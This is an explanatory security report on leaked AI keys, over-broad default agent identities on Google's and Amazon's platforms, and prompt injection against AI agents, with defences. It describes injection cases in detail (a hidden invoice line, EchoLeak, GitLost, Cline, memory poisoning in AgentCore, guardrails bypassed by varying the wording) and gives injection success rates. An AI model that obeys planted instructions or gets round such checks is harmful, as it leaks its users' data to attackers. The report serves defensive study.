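The most widely cited counts of leaked AI keys come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets in code. It scans the code changes ("commits") that developers publish on GitHub, using a large set of detectors, many of them specific to one service. In 2025 it found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, 81% more than the year before.

Some of that growth reflects increased activity on GitHub, where public commits rose by 43% in the same year. Leaked secrets of all kinds rose by 34%, to 28.65 million, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%, while AI secrets per commit rose by roughly 27%. AI keys are still under 5% of the total. Their increase may be due partly to carelessness and partly to the number of new AI services that issue keys.

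GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. It plausibly attributes this to popular setup guides with instructions to paste the key straight into the file. The company could confirm only 2,117 of the secrets (8.8%) as valid. The others may be expired secrets, placeholders, or types that no scanner can test automatically. GitGuardian warns that relying on such tests misses 46% of the secrets it considers critical, so 2,117 is better read as a minimum.

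These numbers don't measure how many keys are stolen. A leaked key may go unnoticed, and a stolen one, like the credentials from the Laravel server, may never have appeared on GitHub. Public code is also the easiest place to look for leaks, but probably not where the problem is worst. According to GitGuardian, private repositories are about six times as likely to contain secrets as public ones, and 28% of the incidents it studied began outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents.

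### The market for resold access

Early buyers of stolen model access mostly wanted to chat, but by autumn 2026 some buyers were using it to break into other people's systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. A week later, Markovic (2026) described in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal more credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A thief with such an agent can use one victim's model to look for another victim's keys.

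On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026, CyberScoop) reports that NCSC officials attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to automated hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The statement confirms that attackers buy resold access, but not how many do. Because attackers can run open models without a reseller, the rise in attacks doesn't measure the size of the resale market. The NCSC also said that the tools offer no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

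Microsoft has sued one group of alleged resellers. In July 2024 it discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, and in December it filed suit in Virginia against ten people (Paganini, 2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced an amended complaint that named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. According to Information Security Buzz, the network had three tiers: people who wrote the tools, people who supplied them to others, and users who generated forbidden content, including intimate images of real people without their consent.

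Microsoft's civil complaint also mentions OAI Reverse Proxy, the program from the first Sysdig case. It alleges that one defendant kept a version adapted for Google Cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that another had a version for Azure. The suit didn't end the wider trade, since the NCSC was still naming resellers 21 months after the amended complaint. Anyone can copy the proxy software for free, and new keys leak every day.

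### What would have stopped the thieves?

AWS's main advice after the Permiso experiment was to avoid long-term keys, because "credentials that do not exist cannot be leaked." In Permiso's case, the heavy use began 41 days after the leak, long after a temporary credential such as a twelve-hour Bedrock key would have expired.

Temporary credentials offer less protection against someone who controls the server, as the intruders in the Laravel case may have, because that person can keep requesting new ones from the metadata service until the owner removes the intruder. Even a key that expires within hours can do harm. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that when the company leaked credentials as a test, strangers first tried them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest. At Brucato's ceiling of $1,920 an hour, a thief with a twelve-hour key could run up about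 $23,000 in charges.

Restrictions on a key reduce what a thief can do with it, and they cost nothing to run. If the Maps key had been limited to Maps, it would not have worked for Gemini, even after Gemini was enabled. When a program runs on a company's own servers, the company can also limit the key to requests from its own IP addresses. That rule would have blocked the sex-chat service, which sent its requests from Moldova. It doesn't work for a key in a web page, because each visitor's requests come from a different address. Google lets owners restrict these keys by website, but Leon notes that callers can get around the check because the website's name is part of the request they send.

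In a cloud account, the administrator can also block the assistant's role from using other models, requesting new ones, or operating in other regions. The region restriction alone would cut Brucato's maximum from $46,080 to $11,520 a day.

Billing alerts notify somebody that costs have jumped, but only the other kind of spending control stops a thief. AWS suggested billing alarms in its reply to Krebs on Security, and Google recommends billing alerts in its documentation on Gemini keys. If an administrator reads a 2 a.m. alert at 8 a.m., the thief has had six more hours to run up as much as $11,520 in charges.

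A spending cap blocks further requests once the account reaches its limit. The cloud provider has to enforce it, because a thief with the key calls the model directly, bypassing the wholesaler's application. Existing quotas work somewhat like caps because they limit tokens per minute. If the invoice assistant needs only 20,000 tokens a minute in one region, a quota at that level would reduce the worst-case bill at the old Claude 2 prices to about $460 a day. But a thief who reaches the limit also shuts out the accounts department. That is easy to accept for an invoice assistant, but a hospital or bank that depends on a model around the clock might prefer to risk the bill.

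Scanning finds leaked keys only in places a scanner can search, so it would not have found the credentials on the Laravel server before the intruders did. When scanning does find a key, it is fast, and AWS warned Permiso on the first day. But the key keeps working until somebody disables it, and owners often don't. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

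One reason may be that disabling a key breaks every program that uses it. Deleting the key from the published code is easier, but copies that thieves have already made still work. Google says it quickly and automatically blocks its auth keys when its systems detect a leak, so the decision isn't left to the owner. In its checklist for owners who suspect a leak, however, Google tells them to create a new key, update the application and disable the old key only once the new one works. This keeps the service up, but the thief's copy also works until the old key is disabled.

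## What can a deployed agent reach with the identity its platform gives it?

Managed agent platforms already follow the usual advice against long-term keys. A customer uploads an agent's code, the platform runs it on machines it manages, and the code fetches temporary credentials from a metadata service, so there is no fixed key for a thief to find on GitHub. But on Google's and Amazon's platforms, the provider's defaults often determine what those credentials permit. Four studies published in the first half of 2026 tested those defaults and found that an agent's identity could reach far more than the agent needed.

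### Why platforms create identities automatically

An agent keeps running after the developer who deployed it has logged off, so it can't depend on that developer's login. The usual solution, described in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, is to give a long-running resource its own identity. That identity's permissions determine what the resource can read, regardless of what its creator can read. By default, the identity is a service agent, which is a service account that Google creates and manages. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google creates it without a request at some point after a customer activates and uses an API that needs it.

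Google also grants the service agent a ready-made role at that point, without knowing what the customer's agents will do. A role that can read every bucket in the project (Google's name for a group of resources with common billing and permissions) works immediately for both an agent that reads invoices and one that reads X-ray scans. A role limited to named buckets would fail for nearly every customer until an administrator edited it. A provider probably learns quickly from support requests and abandoned trials when a default is too narrow, while the harm from a broad default falls on the customer and may never occur.

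Customers of Amazon's platform, Bedrock AgentCore, are expected to supply a role for their agent. If a developer names no role, AWS's starter toolkit, a command-line program for deploying agents, creates one. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* lists "Instant Setup" as the benefit of this. The tutorial in AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* told newcomers to configure their agent with the default values, so a developer could deploy one without opening IAM.

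How many of a role's permissions an attacker can use depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who only influences the model's text is limited to the tools the developers gave the agent. But if the attacker can run code beside the model, for instance through a tampered library, they can fetch the role's credentials from the metadata service, as AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns, and use all of the role's permissions. The studies of default identities mostly assume that the attacker can run code beside the model.

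### A test agent on Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running models and agents. For *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 researchers wrote an agent with Google's development kit and gave it one malicious tool. Whenever anyone called the agent, the tool queried the metadata service and returned the project's name, the agent's identity, a working access token and a list of the token's scopes.

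The identity was the service agent that Google attaches to deployed agents by default. With its token, Unit 42 could list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every file in them. If the wholesaler had put its invoice assistant on Vertex AI with the default settings, one bad library inside the assistant could have copied the payroll files, the backups and the raw scans. The assistant would have had this access without anyone at the wholesaler adding it, whereas in Amazon's cloud a developer would first have had to carelessly add a wildcard to the assistant's role.

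The token also worked on Google's side of the platform. During the deployment, the researchers had noticed the names of private Google repositories in the logs. These held container images, the packaged files from which a platform starts a container. The researchers couldn't access the repositories with an ordinary customer account, but with the service agent's token they downloaded several images that make up the core of the agent service. They could also list other restricted images that they hadn't known about. They read the storage buckets of the tenant project, which Google runs for that one deployment, and found build instructions that named other internal buckets.

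The access had limits. When the researchers tried to access one of those internal buckets, Google denied the request. They also asked Google whether someone with the service agent's credentials could replace the production images and so spread malicious code to other customers. Google said that controls the service agent can't override prevent this, though this is Google's statement and not a test result. On Google's side, the research showed a leak of proprietary code and internal names, but it did not demonstrate any danger to other customers.

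Email and documents were also out of reach, though less securely. The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. But a scope only limits which APIs a token may be used with. The identity also needs an IAM permission for the data, and by default the service agent had none for Workspace, Google's office suite. If an administrator later granted one, perhaps so that an agent could read a shared calendar, the scopes wouldn't limit its use.

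Unit 42's experiment doesn't fully support its summary's warning that an agent could "compromise an entire GCP environment" (GCP is Google Cloud Platform). The storage permissions in the study allow listing and reading, but not changing or deleting. Files in a bucket may well include passwords to other systems, but Unit 42 didn't report using any. The researchers also deployed the agent themselves, so they started with permission to deploy. A more likely victim is a company whose developer deploys a stranger's agent or tool without noticing the extra request in its code.

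### Reaching the same identity from a minor role

An attacker may not need permission to deploy anything. In *Double Agent*, published two months before Unit 42's study, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber described two ways for a user with few permissions to take over a Vertex AI service agent.

Their first route needs permission to update an existing agent. They hid a reverse shell in a standard currency-conversion tool. A reverse shell is code that connects back to the attacker and accepts typed commands. The next call to the tool gave them a command line on the agent's machine, which they used to fetch the service agent's token. Uploading new code normally requires write access to a storage bucket in the project, but Vertex AI also accepted a public bucket from any other account, so the attacker didn't need that access.

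The second route required even less initial access. It used Ray, a software library for spreading AI computations over many machines, which Vertex AI offers as a managed service. A user with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could open a Ray cluster in Google's web console and click a link labelled "Head node interactive shell". The link opened a command line on the cluster's main machine with root privileges, which give full control of it. That machine held the token of a different service agent, which let the read-only user read and change the company's data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's service for analyzing large tables.

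Scopes helped here, though they did little to restrain the token in Unit 42's test. The Ray service agent's role includes permission to create access tokens for other service accounts, which would have let an intruder act as those accounts too. The token's scopes didn't cover those operations, so Google refused when Shparaga and Hasson tried them.

Google told the two XM Cyber researchers that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. That answer is partly reasonable for the first route, because anyone who can change a program's code can usually make it do whatever it has permission to do, in any cloud. But according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a developer who deploys an agent with a custom service account must first hold a separate role on that account. The researchers needed no such role for the default service agent, so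 permission to edit an agent also let them use its identity. The second route is harder to defend, because few administrators would expect a viewer's role to give root access.

### Four wildcards on Amazon's platform

In April 2026 Unit 42 published a study of the roles that Amazon's starter toolkit generates. When a developer launches an agent, the toolkit creates a runtime (the environment the agent runs in), a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image, and a role. The memory store holds past conversations and facts about users for the agent to use later. Many agents also use a code interpreter, a separate environment where they can write and run short programs, for instance to total a column of figures.

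The toolkit names each role after a hash of the agent's name, so ten agents get ten roles. That looks like good practice, but the policies in those roles didn't confine each agent to its own resources. They covered every resource of a given kind in the account:

| Permission in the generated role | What it covered | What an intruder in one agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Download container images | Every repository | Copy the code of other agents and of unrelated programs |
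| Read and write memory | Every memory store | Read other agents' conversations or plant false records |
| Run code in an interpreter | Every code interpreter | Run code under that interpreter's role |
| Call an agent | Every runtime | Send instructions to agents with more access |

The permissions did more harm together than separately. To open another agent's memory, an intruder needs its identifier, which ends in a random string that is impractical to guess. Because the role contained a wildcard, the identifier was the only remaining obstacle, though AWS hadn't designed it as a password. Unit 42 used the first permission to download the other agent's image and found the identifier in a text file inside. With the second permission, the identifier was enough to extract or alter the conversation history.

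An intruder who controls one agent may be able to use a code interpreter to gain permissions that the agent never had. Each interpreter runs under its own role, not the role of the agent that calls it. If the wholesaler's finance team has an interpreter that can read the payroll bucket, an intruder in the holiday-booking agent can send it a program that reads payroll. The wildcard lets the intruder look for such an interpreter, but the intruder gains no new access if every interpreter has a minimal role.

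An intruder has less certain control when calling another agent than when calling an interpreter, which executes whatever program it receives. The intruder can send the agent any request, but the agent's model and code still determine how it responds.

In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) repeated the attack in June for Mitigant, a company that sells simulated cloud attacks. The test set up two agents in one account, gave the toolkit's wildcard role to the first, and used it to attack the second along all four paths. The attack took less than a minute. A single request to the second agent's memory returned customer-support conversations, revenue figures and API credentials for a production system. Mitigant had built both agents, so these contents are an illustration and not evidence of what companies keep in agent memory. The test does confirm that the permissions worked as Unit 42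 described.

Torkura also planted an instruction in the second agent's memory, directing the agent to leak data with each reply. AgentCore periodically condenses recent conversation into long-term records, and it turned the planted message into one of them, so the instruction was in the agent's memory in every new session. Narrowing the first agent's role afterwards would prevent new writes but leave the planted record in place, so after an intrusion of this kind an administrator has to check what is in the memory as well as who can reach it.

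### Ten agents, counted

The blast radius of one agent shows how much the wildcards matter. Suppose the wholesaler runs ten agents on AgentCore, each with one container image, one memory store and one code interpreter. Under scoped roles, an agent can use its own three resources and can't call any other agent. Under the toolkit's roles, it can use everybody's:

| Reachable from one compromised agent | Scoped role | Wildcard role |
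|---|---|---|
| Container images | 1 | 10 |
| Memory stores | 1 | 10 |
| Code interpreters | 1 | 10 |
| Other agents it can call | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 39 |
| Roles it can use or cause to act | 2 | 20 |

The last row counts the roles of the agent and its interpreter in the scoped case, and the roles of all ten agents and all ten interpreters in the wildcard case. The wildcard figures are too low in one respect, because the image permission also covers programs unrelated to agents. Like any such count, they may also be too high, because an agent that receives a strange request may not carry it out.

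Each of the ten agents has 36 routes to things it doesn't need, so the account contains 360 such routes. With n agents the total is 4n(n − 1), which grows faster than the number of agents. Adding an eleventh agent raises the total to 440 even if nobody edits a policy, whereas with scoped roles it stays at zero.

The wildcards also make every agent as exposed as the weakest one. Assume, purely for illustration, that each agent has a 2% chance of being taken over in a given year and that these events are independent. With scoped roles, the chance that an intruder in some agent can read the personnel agent's memory is 2%, because the intruder must get into that agent. With wildcard roles, any of the ten will do:

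```
1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 0.183, or about 18%
```

If all ten agents can be compromised through the same flawed library, the difference shrinks, because an attacker can reach everything anyway. But agents in one company usually differ in exposure. A chatbot on the public website attracts far more attackers than an agent that only the personnel department can open, and the toolkit's roles let an attacker who compromises the chatbot reach the personnel agent too.

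Vertex AI agents in the same project have a similar problem because, by default, they all share one service agent. According to Shparaga and Hasson, its permissions include every operation on agents' memories across the project, so anyone who takes over one agent can read and rewrite the others' memories.

### What the providers replied, and what has changed

After Unit 42 reported the finding on 17 November 2025, AWS's security team conceded that the generated roles give agents more access than least privilege allows, and told customers not to use them in production. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the roles were meant for development and testing. Google revised its documentation to set out which accounts and service agents Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account and grant it only the access the agent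 needs.

Google's recommendation works, but the administrator has to create several accounts and trim the permissions of each. According to Google's setup instructions, a custom account likely needs the predefined role "Agent Platform User", and Google notes on its access-control page that predefined roles often contain more permissions than necessary. A customer who creates one account and uses it for all ten agents would also still have the sharing problem.

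Both companies have since done more than issue warnings, but neither has fully fixed the problem. AWS now recommends the newer AgentCore CLI instead of the starter toolkit. As of 3 December 2026, the sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* doesn't allow an agent to read memory, run code interpreters or call other agents. It still lets the agent download any container image in the same account and region. An agent with this role could therefore copy another agent's code and find that agent's memory identifier, but couldn't open the memory.

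However, a sample policy is weak evidence of what a tool will generate. The guide to the old toolkit also shows a role without memory permissions, but Unit 42 found those permissions in the role that the toolkit created. In June 2026, AWS still described the policies created by the newer program as unsuitable for production. The sample role on the December page allows an action that issues an access token for any user name the caller supplies. The same page advises customers whose applications hold verified sign-in tokens to deny that action in production.

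The wildcards can also return through AWS's ready-made policy for people who work with the platform. AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess* prints the policy in full. It permits every AgentCore action on every AgentCore resource, and reading files from every bucket in the account. AWS recommends copying only the parts an application requires. A developer who attaches the whole policy to an agent's role to get rid of an error message would give the agent broader permissions than the toolkit did.

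Google now offers a better alternative, called "agent identity", which gives each agent its own identity. By default, an agent can use this identity only to call models, write logs and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. It can't access the customer's buckets until somebody grants it permission. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent's token works only in the environment for which Google issued it, so Google rejects the request if a thief copies the token and tries it elsewhere. Malicious code inside the agent could presumably still use the token there, so the narrow permissions probably matter more than the limit on where the token works.

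But customers have to choose this option. As of August 2026, Google's setup instructions recommended agent identity but still listed the shared service agent as the default. Google has changed the deployment procedure since Unit 42's test, so the original attack code may no longer run, but the default identity is the same.

### Is a warning an adequate fix?

Providers can reasonably argue for leaving the matter to documentation. A provider can't know which data an agent needs, and AWS points out that no single least-privilege policy fits every project. Developers want a trial to work right away, and a trial in an empty account puts little at risk. Changing a default can also break agents that customers already rely on.

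These arguments explain why a default role might be missing some permissions, but not why it should include other agents' memories. The toolkit had just created the agent's memory store and image repository, so it had their names and could have written them into the role. For images, AWS's own guide shows how small the change is:

```
generated:  arn:aws:ecr:region:accountId:repository/*
scoped:     arn:aws:ecr:region:accountId:repository/bedrock-agentcore-your-agent-name
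```

The customer's business data is different, because the provider can't guess which bucket an agent should read. Google's agent identity therefore starts with access to no buckets, and the developer grants it access to the right one. The developer spends a few minutes on this and sees an error message or two.

A warning also tends to miss the developers who need it, because those who accept the default role are the least likely to read the permissions page. Those who study the page would probably have written their own role anyway. A trial often becomes a production system just because colleagues start to use it, and no step in the toolkit's procedure marks the change. A new warning doesn't change the roles already attached to running agents, either.

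Documentation is therefore useful only as a stopgap. Giving new agents narrow roles by default, while leaving existing agents unchanged until their owners move them, would avoid most of the breakage. Google took a similar gradual approach with its unrestricted API keys, after first calling their behavior intended too.

Until then, customers have to find the old identities themselves. On Google Cloud these are easy to overlook because the console's IAM page shows service agents only after the administrator ticks a box to include roles that Google granted. Each deployed agent's `effectiveIdentity` field shows the identity in use, and if it contains a service agent's address, the agent still has the default. On AWS, an administrator can search for roles whose names begin with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime`, the prefix the toolkit uses.

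On AWS the administrator can also protect a memory store directly by attaching an access policy to it, a feature Jinno noticed in March 2026 in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*. As with the invoice bucket, the policy needs an explicit deny, here for everyone except the agent that owns the memory and the staff who maintain it. Otherwise other agents could still get in through the wildcards in their roles.

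## What happens when an agent with cloud permissions reads hostile instructions?

An attacker who can't run code beside an agent can still write text that the agent will read. If the model follows instructions in that text, the agent uses its permissions on behalf of an attacker who has none, which makes it a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explained the term through an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

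### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, which it did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

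Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was meant to write statistics with the operators' permission and debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to specify which permission a request relied on. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the operators widened the compiler's permissions.

A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Tymshare's programmers instead let a program declare which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit their holder to use it. A customer would then give the compiler a capability for the output file. Customers have no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't pass one on.

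Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies this diagnosis to AI agents, which also combine their own authority with requests from people who lack it. Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name, but whoever writes a document that an agent reads can influence which tools the agent calls and with what arguments.

### An invoice with a hidden line

So far, the wholesaler's assistant can only look things up. Suppose its developers add a tool that emails payment confirmations to suppliers through Amazon's email service. An attacker who has broken into Holm Timber's mailbox then sends a March invoice with an extra line in white type on a white background. The line is an instruction to list the payments made to every other supplier and email the list to an address the attacker controls.

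Marta can't see the line, but the search service extracts text whatever its color. When she asks whether the company has paid the invoice, the line reaches the model along with her question. If the model follows it, the application makes these calls:

| Call | Why the cloud or database allows it | Whose wish it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Search the invoices | The assistant's role may use the search service | Marta's |
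| Look up Holm Timber's payment | The assistant's database user may read payments | Marta's |
| Look up all other suppliers' payments | The same user may read the same table | The attacker's |
| Email the list | The assistant's role may send email | The attacker's |

IAM and the database receive permitted requests from a valid identity, but not the information in the last column. A rule limiting who can receive the assistant's email would block the fourth call, but only because the address isn't allowed. Marta gets a correct answer about Holm Timber and has no reason to suspect anything.

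Removing the email tool would eliminate the most obvious way for data to leak, but there may be others. For example, if the chat window automatically loads outside images in an answer, its requests for them can carry data to an outside server.

### EchoLeak, GitLost and Cline

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a data leak they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. An outsider sent one email, and when Copilot later retrieved it while answering an employee, internal data went to an outside server without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft's entry for the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE-2025-32711, reproduced by GCVE (2025), classes it as "AI command injection" that discloses information.

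According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the vulnerability in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. The attack route worked in a widely used product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none".

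Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because they disagreed about whether the harm extended beyond the flawed component's own authority. Both answers are defensible for a confused deputy like Copilot, which read only data it was allowed to read, but did so on behalf of an attacker who wasn't allowed to read any of it.

In August 2025, OpenAI fixed a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring could have missed it.

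In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on workflows GitHub had introduced, in which an AI agent reads and responds to issues, the public reports that users file about a project. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agent that could post comments and read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by varying the wording. They used their own repositories, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed attacks on anyone else. The agent didn't need access to private code to answer public questions, so ordinary least privilege would have prevented this leak.

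Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, gave an agent permissions that looked narrower. From December 2025, the company used Claude to sort issues that any GitHub user could open. The agent could run shell commands and read the code, but not change it. However, its job shared a cache of files kept between jobs with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue title and reach those credentials through the cache.

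The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026. Cline acted only when Khan went public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. The altered version was available for eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which attributes the theft of the token to prompt injection. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the token could have been stolen this way and that someone misused it, but offers no direct evidence that the thief used prompt injection. Cline has since removed the vulnerable agent and decided that any similar automation in future will have no shell access.

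### How often do injections succeed?

AI developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which report how a model performed in tests before release. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder give figures from three cards that Anthropic released in 2026. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injected text in response to earlier failures.

| Model | Test | Success rate | Reported by |
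|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Constrained coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
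| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The highest and lowest success rates in this table, 78.6% and 0%, belong to the same model, so a success rate means little without the setting and the number of attempts. If each attack on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about 86% of the scenarios by the tenth attempt. They had succeeded in only 78.6% by the 200th, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The two rates at 200 attempts also match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios.

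Models have improved quickly. On the Gray Swan test, Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but also warns that the model is in some respects more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests for injections typed directly into a chat, but higher ones for injections that arrive through tools and outside content, as a hostile invoice would.

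If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also choose the attacks that work best and can repeat them. If Gray Swan's 2.0% rate carried over to real applications, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 20 of them.

The application around the model also matters. The security vendor Reco planted a fake routing note in a customer record read by an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. The agent, which used Fable 5, was instructed to treat such records purely as data, yet it followed the note and searched for another company's deals. This is one example from a company with products to sell, but the set-up closely resembles the wholesaler's.

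### What still holds when the model is fooled?

Since some injections will succeed, the defences differ most in what they guarantee afterwards.

| Defence | What it guarantees if the model follows hostile text | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that classifies text | Nothing | Legitimate documents that look suspicious |
| Labels around untrusted text | Nothing | Some reliability on ordinary tasks |
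| Plan fixed before the model reads any documents | Documents can't add tool calls | Tasks whose next step depends on a document |
| Separation of private data from outside communication | Data can't leave through the closed channels | Some messages, links or outside sources |
| Human approval | The agent waits for a person before acting | Staff time |
| Authorization check outside the model | Calls that break a rule don't run | Legitimate calls that the rules didn't foresee |

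A filter is the easiest defense to add because the rest of the application stays the same. Microsoft had one in front of Copilot, but according to Reddy and Gujral, the EchoLeak email got past it by reading like a normal business request. Filtering is harder still with invoices, because "Please disregard our previous invoice and use the new account details" might come from an honest supplier or a thief. A filter strict enough to stop the fraudulent message will also delay payments to honest suppliers.

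Attackers can also split an instruction across several documents. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested detectors on attacks that became visible only across several sessions. One detector judged each session alone and another read the whole log at once, and both caught attacks about half as often as they did on an easier set. This suggests that giving a detector more text isn't enough to solve the problem. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models, and Azarafrooz works for a company in this field.

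### The classifier that caught half

In *aiAuthZ* (July 2026), Kodathala ran a content classifier on eight attacks, and it flagged four. The way Kodathala built the attack set explains much of that score, so it is not a clean measure of how weak filters are.

The attacks came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents that had email, chat, files and shell access. The study describes 11 cases, and Kodathala counts seven of them as failures of identity or authorization. Typically, someone who wasn't the agent's owner asked for something only the owner was allowed to request. Kodathala adapted eight scenarios from the study, including two with instructions planted in retrieved documents.

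These attacks are ordinary requests from the wrong person. The classifier, like the Llama Guard system the paper cites, was of a type that looks for harmful content. A polite request to read a file contains none, whoever makes it. The score therefore shows that a content-safety classifier is a poor substitute for an authorization check, but not how well a purpose-built injection detector would do. The test also included only eight attacks, and catching four of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, even if they were a random sample. Kodathala selected them while evaluating a product designed for this kind of failure.

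### Separating instructions, data and ways out

Some developers leave the hostile text in place and try to make the model ignore it. In spotlighting, the application marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Kodathala tried this on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in agents' work. With no defence, neither of the two models completed an attack. With spotlighting, Gemini 3 Flash completed two of 20 attacks, and Fable 5's success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. The test was too small to show that spotlighting does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

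CaMeL, a research system that Kodathala describes but didn't test, provides a stronger separation. It turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted data can affect the plan. For Marta's question, the program would find Holm Timber's invoice, look up that payment and report the result. The hidden line could still falsify a value, such as the invoice total, but it couldn't add a search for other suppliers. CaMeL also attaches capabilities to data to limit where tools can send it, much as Hardy proposed for files. It is less suited to open-ended requests. If Marta asks the assistant to "do whatever this letter from the supplier requires", CaMeL can't write the program until a model has read the letter.

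A company can also break the route that leaked data takes without changing the model. A leak like EchoLeak requires one agent to have access to private data, text from an outsider and a channel to the outside. After the flaw became public, Microsoft offered settings that keep Copilot from processing external email or email with certain sensitivity labels, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*. These settings make Copilot less useful, because an employee whose project depends on a client's emails will get incomplete answers.

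The wholesaler can't keep outside text away from an assistant whose job is to read suppliers' invoices, so it has to restrict what the assistant can send. The email tool could accept only an invoice number, take the recipient from the supplier's file and fill in a fixed template. Even if the assistant followed the hidden line, it couldn't enter a different address or add a list of payments. Staff would have to write any unusual message themselves.

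Requiring human approval lets the agent keep its full range of actions but takes up someone's time. Suppose the accounts department asks 200 questions a day, each with four tool calls, and each approval takes ten seconds. Approving all 800 calls would take more than two hours a day, and the people doing it would probably stop reading the requests. Requiring approval only for outgoing emails, perhaps 20 a day, would take just over three minutes. The approval screen has to show the actual recipient and contents, because a model that has followed injected instructions may also write a misleading summary.

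### Checking calls outside the model

aiAuthZ, the product Kodathala was testing, is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway verifies the cryptographic signature on each user's message to establish who is asking. It then checks every tool call against rules about that person's role, the call's arguments and how often the tool has run.

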